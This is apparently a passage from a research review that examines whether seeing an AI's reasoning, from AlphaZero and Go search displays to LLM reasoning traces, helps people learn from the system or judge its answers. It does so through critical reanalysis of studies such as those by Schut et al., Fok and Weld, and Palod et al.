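Strong players may be able to work out the reasons if they see how a game would continue. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't, and then teach those ideas to the players.

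They began by taking the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one, and recording the network's internal activity after every move of each. Call these lists of numbers z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for the worse one. They then looked for another list of numbers, v, that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so v gives each position a score, and the good plan has to score at least as high as the bad one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the entries in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so that v represents something simple. As written, a v of all zeros would also qualify, so in practice the method needs a minimum margin. Each v is a candidate concept, meaning something the good plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding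 something, the inequality is reversed.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, which means it would score about 61% against the other. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
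2. They checked whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the example positions. It trained on some examples and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each v from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity during grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

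Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both the second and third filters. The novelty test uses AlphaZero's network to analyze human games and relies on a sample of 17,184 positions, so a concept could count as novel even if some grandmaster has known it for years.

Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations from its search. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

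| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters saw something closer to a fixed printout of a search display, and they had to find the reasons in it themselves. They got no verbal reasons, and nobody named the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together.

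One puzzle shows how that can work. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead put it further up the board, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws out a pawn move that weakens the shelter around Black's king, although it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the grandmaster calls the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6", referring to the pawn's move to the h6 square. The grandmaster might not have seen this from the move alone, but a few continuations were enough.

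It's harder to say how much the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors from zero. But 0.12 can't be the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.32. That puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, a result that chance would produce about one time in fifty. This is still reasonable evidence that scores went up.

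Without a control group, though, it's unclear why the scores went up. After a dozen puzzles with surprising answers, a player might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for such moves anyway. That is a fair point, but even a world champion would learn something about the kind of answer these puzzles tend to have.

The researchers did run a suitable control on the AI student, which improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when it trained on examples of the concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions in the same way before taking the final test. Another group could have seen AlphaZero's moves without the continuations. Without these comparisons, the study shows that continuations without words may be enough for a world-class player, but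 not that they were necessary.

The scoring adds some noise. According to the 2023 version, grandmasters in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one, and these answers counted as wrong. They may have partly learned the idea, or they may have considered the move and rejected it.

### Why not explain the ideas in words?

Schut and colleagues avoided written explanations partly because they found the concepts hard to describe. They describe one roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which wouldn't help a player choose a move. They also point out that any description has to use existing words, so it will make a new idea sound like an old one.

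How the networks work may add to the problem. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to detect six ideas that chess players use, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. The network processes a position in 18 successive layers. In the early layers, the best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time for clearly defined ideas. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, which is close to guessing if half of the test positions contained the idea.

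If the network layers nearest the final choice of move don't represent a position in human terms, any explanation has to be translated into those terms and may leave out what made the move good. This might be why a strong program can show players a good move and a convincing continuation, while a written reason for the move sounds vague.

I would be wrong to treat this as settled, so the alternatives matter.

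## Does learning from an AI carry over to judging it?

The Go and chess studies measured how well people play, but an overseer doesn't play. Using them as evidence about oversight takes an argument, which could go like this:

1. Go players improved more once they could see a program's search display than when they could see only its moves.
2. They improved because of the reasons in the display.
3. People who get better at a task also get better at spotting an AI's errors in it.
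4. An overseer can use an AI's reasoning in much the same way as a Go player can.

If all of this is true, showing overseers an AI's reasoning should help them judge its output. The Go records support the first claim better than the second. Tournament records can't test the claims about error-spotting and overseers.

### Does skill help in spotting errors?

Skill probably helps at least a little. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that people can verify an AI's recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. A Go player who has learned why a certain kind of move fails will presumably notice when another program plays one.

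An overseer's skill also matters after they reject an answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Working alone, Avery gets 80% of images right and Blake gets 50%. With the AI, Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both reject the same answers, but Avery replaces more of them with correct ones. So learning from an AI could improve oversight even if it didn't help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

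This is the best case for transfer, and I think it's a good one, but it's limited by how much skill a person needs to judge the AI. By the measure that Choi and colleagues used, professionals' opening moves at the end of 2019 were still more than a percentage point worse, on average, than the program's best move. When such a player disagrees with the program, the program is usually right, and the player may well be unable to see its rare mistakes. Extra skill is more useful when the AI makes errors the person can catch, such as an invented reference or a wrong sign.

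Direct evidence is limited, partly because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 experiment, compared experienced tutors with people recruited online on judgements about tutoring. The online group did slightly better overall, but this is weak evidence against transfer. Years in a job are a poor measure of skill at a particular judgement, and the two groups did about equally well without any AI, so the tutors had no measurable advantage in skill to carry over.

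### How an overseer's position differs from a player's

A professional Go player can study with a program for months, while someone overseeing an AI may see each answer only once, for a minute.

The player also gets feedback from the win estimate, while an overseer who approves a wrong answer may never find out. Cabitza and Vicente varied the feedback in an experiment that *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses. They gave 289 medical students AI advice, advice with the AI's confidence, or feedback after every case on whether the student and the AI had been right. The students then diagnosed 30 cases alone. But the right answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student who had only become more likely to say "positive" would score as well as one who had learned to diagnose.

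A player can also try out her own moves on the program, but an overseer can't test her own ideas on a fixed reasoning trace. If the overseer is working with a chatbot, she can ask a follow-up question, but the answer is more text from the model she is supposed to be checking.

The biggest difference between learning from an AI and judging it is probably how often the AI is wrong. A Go player can treat a superhuman program as correct, but an overseer is needed only because some of the AI's answers are wrong. The player reads an explanation to learn why an answer is right, while the overseer reads it to check whether the answer is right. People may do neither if they can simply accept the answer.

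### Learning from recommendations and explanations

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI while they use it to make decisions. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in three questions. The first tested whether the participant already knew it, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested whether they had learned it.

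Two kinds of help involved no AI. After answering, participants read "Correct" or "Not quite", either alone or with a sentence stating the fact. The third kind came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant and varied by experiment. In the first experiment, participants saw a recommended answer and the explanatory sentence before choosing. In the second, they chose first, then saw both and could change their answers. In the third, they saw the sentence but no recommendation.

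The scores below show improvement since the first question as a share of the largest possible improvement, so going from 50% right to 75% right scores 0.5.

| AI help | Participants | Improvement while helped by AI | Learning after AI help | Learning after "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learning after that plus the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
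| Own choice first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them detectably more than being told "Correct" or "Not quite". Gajos and Mamykina think this is because people who see the answer can just accept it, while people who see only "avocados are a significant source of fat" have to work out for themselves which meal to choose.

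None of the experiments directly compared the explanation alone with the recommendation plus explanation, so the contrast relies on one significant result and one non-significant one. The Go study has the same weakness, but the evidence for a difference is stronger here. The explanation alone beat the "Correct" or "Not quite" baseline by 0.204, while the recommendation with explanation beat it by 0.017. I estimate from the reported test statistics that these two gains differ by very roughly 2.4 standard errors. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid, but a replication of the third with only volunteers gave the same pattern.

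Some of the effect may also come from green arrows on the screen, which pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255).

This result is hard to apply to oversight, because an overseer has to see the AI's answer to judge it. An oversight interface could use the design that helped people learn only by delaying the answer. Having people make their own choice first produced no learning here, though it seems a sensible precaution.

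Still, the Meal Assistant was always right, although participants were told only that it was right most of the time. The experiment suggests that many people don't think hard about an explanation that comes with an answer, but it doesn't show whether they would miss a mistake in the explanation, because there were none to catch.

Das and Chernova's chess beginners did improve when they saw moves and reasons together. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who play chess tend to be engaged in the game anyway. The beginners also practised over three days and saw how their games turned out, while the meal test took a median of six minutes.

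Newer experiments agree only in part, and they aren't direct replications. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with an AI's help finished the round with about 27 of 64 discs, against 22 for people without help. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI, but they still rated their own success higher. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But weaker solvers may simply have been more likely to ask.

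*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports contrary evidence from cancer-diagnosis experiments. Novices practised on scans with an AI that gave only the location of a nodule and the probability that it was malignant. They then did better on new scans, without the AI, than novices who had practised alone. They had learned from answers without reasons, much as Karlsson suspects Go players did.

### When reasoning makes checking cheaper

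Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, a person wants to check an AI's claim that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The drawn route is like a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes the check quick. It can prove only that there is a way out, because if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another one that doesn't.

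Most explanations in the surveyed experiments aren't like this. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that most affected its prediction, such as age and past arrests. The list may describe the program's calculation accurately and still not show whether the prediction is right, because it can look reasonable or odd in either case.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five cases, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing how the studies had come out. It would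 be more convincing if someone had classified them without seeing the results.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly with 731 people, using mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the chosen exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

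Seeing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. We would expect this if overreliance depends on how much effort it takes to check an answer, since a large maze is harder to solve without the path than a small one.

The researchers then gave other participants the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the written path than with the highlighted one, and about as many as with no explanation. So the written path contained the information they needed, but using it took too much work. Reasoning traces are also text, and are often much longer than these written paths.

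Making errors easier to see helped a great deal. In one version, the path turned blue after going through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This was a small exploratory test, but it suggests that people don't inevitably accept whatever an AI tells them. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

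In the mazes, though, the path shown for every wrong answer visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues liken the path to a chess program showing how a game might continue, but a continuation that leads to a bad position contains only legal moves, so it has no equivalent visible error.

Fok and Weld propose, but did not test, a variant that seems closer to chess, in which the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. A path to the recommended exit can't show that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would. Go and chess displays show alternative moves, which helps, but the win estimates for those moves come from the program being judged.

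A test outside mazes also fits the account based on the effort of checking. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used logic questions from the American law school entrance test and visual puzzles in which people find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In the visual puzzles, 27 participants went from 37% correct on their own to 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, they scored 49% but became more confident.

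On the logic questions, the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The group with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%). Each group had only 20 people. One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, but they have to match a description of shapes to the picture.

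### When is a check worth making?

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice: people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. A simple formula captures the idea. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always finds the error. Accepting without checking costs p × L on average, so a person checks when

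p × L > c.

Suppose p is 0.1 and L is 100, so the expected loss is 10. The overseer doesn't check if checking costs 15, but she does if the AI's reasoning cuts that cost to 5.

But she has to rely on her own estimate of p. If the reasoning is also so fluent that she now puts the chance of an error at 0.04, when it is still 0.1, the expected loss seems to be 4 and she accepts the answer without checking. She didn't check without the reasoning either, so she is no worse off, but she gets no benefit from it.

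She can also end up worse off. If each check had originally cost 8 instead of 15, she would have checked every answer. With the fluent reasoning she checks none, so she loses an average of 10 per answer instead of 8, even though the reasoning made checking cheaper.

The assumption that a check always finds the error is also generous. If a check finds only half of the errors, as can happen when wrong answers come with plausible reasons, the expected saving drops from 10 to 5, and a check that costs 5 only breaks even. Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is very reliable. At p = 0.01, a check has to cost less than 1 to produce a net saving, however good the explanation is.

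These numbers are invented, and people don't do this calculation in their heads. But they do seem to skip explanations when they expect to gain little from them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of the participants shown an attention test hidden inside an AI's explanation failed it. In all of those trials, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to keep reading. The paper acknowledges that the test was too well hidden, which makes the 87% hard to interpret.

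### Two AI results in mathematics

Checking costs can be tiny without any reasoning, or enormous with it. Two mathematical results from 2026 show both.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a constant other than zero, nearby points never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that distant points then never do either, so the map can always be reversed.

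In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map sends three different points to the same place:

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

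Anyone can check this by substituting the numbers. The last part of the map, for instance, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as required. The determinant takes longer by hand, but it is −2 everywhere. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, and other machine checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

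To check the map, nobody needed to see how the AI had found it, so c in the formula was already close to zero. But mathematicians learned little from the map alone about why the conjecture fails. Tao's post rebuilds the map from simpler ideas, at much greater length than the check, and he still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Without its reasoning, the output is just "the conjecture is true". An overseer can't test that by putting in numbers, so they have to check the argument.

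Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, hadn't yet understood the AI's proof of it when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He says he believed it because the proof checker Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. He had written about an attempted solution in 2019 that turned out to be wrong, so he knew that a written argument wasn't enough.

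Lean checks every step of the proof, which would take a specialist weeks. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture. The proof doesn't have to resemble the way the model found it. Fok and Weld similarly argue that when people judge a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

Without such a tool, even a complete argument can take a lot of work to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Lean had accepted this proof as well, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the written version very hard to follow. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first impression: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."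 A doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis has no equivalent of Lean, so if the reasoning is that hard to follow, she may be better off examining the patient again.

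## Do non-experts judge AI answers better when they see the reasoning?

Most people who have to judge an AI's answer are not specialists and have no proof checker. The closest test so far of whether seeing the reasoning helps them is an experiment by Palod and colleagues, which used DeepSeek R1's answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. There were five groups of about 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned $3 for taking part and 25 cents for every correct judgement.

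For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might find it given more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who said they knew the answer wrote it down. Participants then saw R1's answer and decided whether it was correct. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation that argued only for the answer, or a two-sided explanation.

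| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues don't report d', so the last column is a calculation from the two published percentages in each row.

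People who saw the AI's reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted almost exactly the same share of the wrong answers. Overall, 60.5% of judgements were correct in the group that saw the reasoning, compared with 53.1% in the answer-only group.

If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance would have risen to about 70% for wrong answers when it rose to 75% for right ones. Even the one-sided explanations seem to have contained some information about which answers were right, perhaps because the arguments for wrong answers were a little less convincing.

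### Why Palod and colleagues conclude the opposite

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", partly because people accepted more answers when they saw either one. Only half of the answers were right, but people accepted 64.5% of them with the trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation, compared with 57.3% when they saw the answer alone.

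The two-sided explanation led to the same overall accuracy as the trace, but people who saw it accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. People who read the traces accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, the two-sided explanation is the better choice.

They suspect that readers recognise in a trace the phrases a human expert uses when solving a problem, and infer that the answer must be right. As for why post-hoc explanations persuade, they point out that developers train these models to produce text that satisfies users.

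However, some of their claims go further than their data. They write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with showing no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, the answer-only group had the most false trust, at 47.3%. The trace group had 41.9%, and the other three groups had between 40.9% and 43.9%.

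A footnote in the paper acknowledges this and suggests that the answer-only group did badly because people with limited knowledge can't tell right from wrong when they see only an answer. But if they can tell slightly better with an explanation, the explanation has informed them.

All four explanations reduced false trust below the answer-only level, though the paper says only the two-sided explanation did. People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with both the two-sided explanation and the summary, but the paper reports this only for the two-sided explanation.

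The numbers better support a narrower conclusion, that the trace helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. That is disappointing for an overseer whose main job is to stop errors. Still, the trace was informative and not merely persuasive, because an answer accepted by someone who had read it was somewhat more likely to be right.

### How certain is the benefit?

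The groups were small, and each made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the trace's effect on accepting right answers would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. For wrong answers, it would run from -14 to +14 points. So the trace could have substantially raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers, even though the study found no change.

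The difference in d' between the trace and answer-only groups is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26. If traces had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Even this is optimistic, because the judgements weren't independent. Each person made eight judgements, and someone who accepts everything affects all eight. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, including two that R1 got wrong, so half of the evidence about wrong answers comes from two problems. If R1's mistake was well hidden in one of those traces, traces would look worse at exposing errors than they usually are.

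Palod and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. It compares every other group with the group that saw the two-sided explanation, so it doesn't directly compare the trace with the answer alone, which is the comparison that matters most here. In the model, people judged more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer only (p = 0.032), and about as accurately with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. If the two-sided explanation improved accuracy, the trace probably did too.

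But it isn't clear that either did. In the same appendix, a simpler interval for the two-sided explanation's accuracy advantage over the answer alone runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero. An experiment would need roughly 75 people per group to detect a difference of 0.42 in d' four times out of five, and more if each person's judgements tend to go the same way.

### People who already knew the answer

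The experiment was meant for people who couldn't check the answers themselves, but some participants said they knew the answer to a problem straight away. The table shows the share of correct judgements, grouped by what participants said before seeing R1's answer. The number of judgements, in brackets, isn't in the paper but follows from its percentages and totals.

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
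|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% (35) | 63.6% (11) | 79.2% (24) | 76.9% (13) | 61.5% (13) |
| Might solve it given time | 47.4% (97) | 61.7% (94) | 51.8% (83) | 61.0% (105) | 64.0% (89) |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% (60) | 58.9% (95) | 57.0% (93) | 51.2% (82) | 56.7% (90) |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. Palod and colleagues expected this, because these people could compare R1's answer with their own. The trace group included only 11 judgements from people who knew the answer, too few to conclude that the trace confused them.

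By chance, 35 judgements in the answer-only group came from people who knew the answer, compared with 11 in the trace group. Those judgements raised the answer-only group's score, so the overall figures probably understate how much the trace helped everyone else.

Without them, people who saw only the answer accepted 52% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing. People who saw the trace accepted 74% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. Their d' was 0.57, compared with −0.15 for the answer-only group, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that traces help, and it comes from the people the experiment was designed for.

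This calculation needs some caution because nobody planned it before the results were in, and it again treats the judgements as independent. Exam questions can be tricky enough to make wrong answers look better than right ones, but some of the answer-only group's poor score is probably bad luck. If the group's true accuracy was 50% instead of 47%, the trace's advantage would fall from 13 points to about 10.

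According to Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations helped most when people weren't confident that they could solve a problem. That holds for people who might have solved it, although two-sided explanations beat the trace by only about two percentage points. Among people who couldn't solve it, those who saw the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust.

The summary did little to help people who might have solved the problem. Those who saw it were 51.8% accurate, ten points below those who saw the trace. People in this group may know enough to check individual steps, many of which a summary leaves out. The difference could be due to chance, but it's worth knowing about because most users of commercial models get a summary.

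### Traces that people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This ranking is odd because the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had no information about how R1 reached its answers.

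Raw traces take effort to read, which may explain their low rating. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people who read R1's traces reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than people who read summaries or explanations of the traces.

Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. They accepted 35.6% of the answers whose traces they called unhelpful, and judged 66.7% of those correctly. The published percentages imply that people accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers with "helpful" traces, but only 11 of the 49 with "unhelpful" ones.

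Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. That is hard to establish because participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer. People will naturally find the reasoning more sensible if they have just accepted the answer than if they have rejected it.

Whether people found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They called the reasoning helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. An overseer who accepted every answer whose reasoning seemed helpful would accept about half of the wrong answers.

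### Larger experiments

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested 559 people on ten logic problems in the style of the American law school entrance test. Participants worked on the problems with an AI chatbot, which answered five of the ten correctly. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

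| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any reasoning would improve people's scores. The summary didn't. The experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about two percentage points, since the 95% interval for the summary's effect runs from about 0.4 fewer problems solved to 0.2 more. Yet people who saw the summaries trusted the AI more.

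The full-trace group did clearly worse than the others, but the trace may not be the cause, because the model and the button also differed. This group used gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5, which the other groups used, doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but their explanations could still have differed in quality.

A participant who copied the chatbot every time would score five, so the full-trace group's score of 5.46 could mean that its members relied on the AI more. Their comments fit this explanation, since about 35% described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with about 28% in the summary group. Another 10% found the traces a burden, and some of them asked the chatbot for a shorter version.

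This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which explanations raised people's scores on questions from the same law school test by 24 percentage points. That experiment deserves less weight because it was much smaller, so its estimate could be far too high. Its explanations may also have been better than GPT-5's summaries.

Neither result can be converted directly into d'. Fernandes and colleagues counted how many problems participants solved, which depends on participants' own skill at logic as well as their judgement of the AI. They didn't ask participants to accept or reject the AI's answer.

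*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closer to answering this question because it reports separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. In this preregistered experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, and some participants saw plain-language explanations with its advice. Across all conditions, people followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. That gives a d', a measure of how well people told the two apart, of roughly 0.3. Interfaces that showed more information didn't help people distinguish right advice from wrong.

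### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

An overseer may also have information that the AI lacks. A manager who has met a job applicant knows things that aren't in the application. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this case by having 752 people decide whether to hire made-up candidates.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and they knew that the AI couldn't see it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and some saw three.

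When the screen showed personality fit, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short version and 81.7% if they saw the long version. Those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often even though they had already made up their own minds and knew it was missing the most important fact.

The extra information also raised accuracy less when people saw reasoning. The gain was 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. A higher starting point may partly explain this, as Chen and colleagues note that reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was a good idea, and so left less room for improvement in the second. The smaller gain is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the rise in agreement.

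The AI's argument about education and experience could be sound and its recommendation still wrong because of personality fit. Reading the argument carefully would not reveal this, because the reasoning contains no mistake to find. The overseer has to remember that the argument leaves out personality fit, and a fluent argument about education and experience may draw attention away from it.

### Reasoning in a data assistant

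*The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025) reports a more positive result. In the experiment, 84 people analysed data with an AI assistant that either showed or hid its reasoning. People who saw the reasoning did better on "representational fidelity", which roughly means that a user gets complete, clear and correct information from a system. The data also suggested that seeing the reasoning indirectly helped people do the tasks better. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) cites this experiment as a demonstration that showing reasoning can improve how people and AI work together.

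A larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Effective use of open data portals for social good* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2026), 223 people in Texas used an AI assistant to answer three questions about public spending, such as which state agency had spent the most in 2024. In a separate test, the assistant was right 80% of the time. Its typical mistakes included adding up the wrong figures and reporting millions instead of billions.

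Half of the participants could see the steps the assistant took, including its search terms, the tables it found and a plain description of each database query. In principle, a non-expert can use this reasoning. For example, someone who asked about 2024 and sees a query for 2023 can spot the problem without knowing any programming.

The researchers also varied whether participants could browse the data tables themselves.

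| | Steps hidden | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly, with data tables | 51% | 54% |
| Tasks answered correctly, without data tables | 62% | 62% |
| Self-rated fidelity (1–7), with data tables | 4.46 | 5.03 |
| Self-rated fidelity (1–7), without data tables | 5.39 | 5.47 |

The reasoning steps made people rate the information more highly, mainly when the data tables were also on screen. They had almost no effect on how many tasks people got right. Averaged over both versions of the interface, the difference was about 1.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly −5 to 8).

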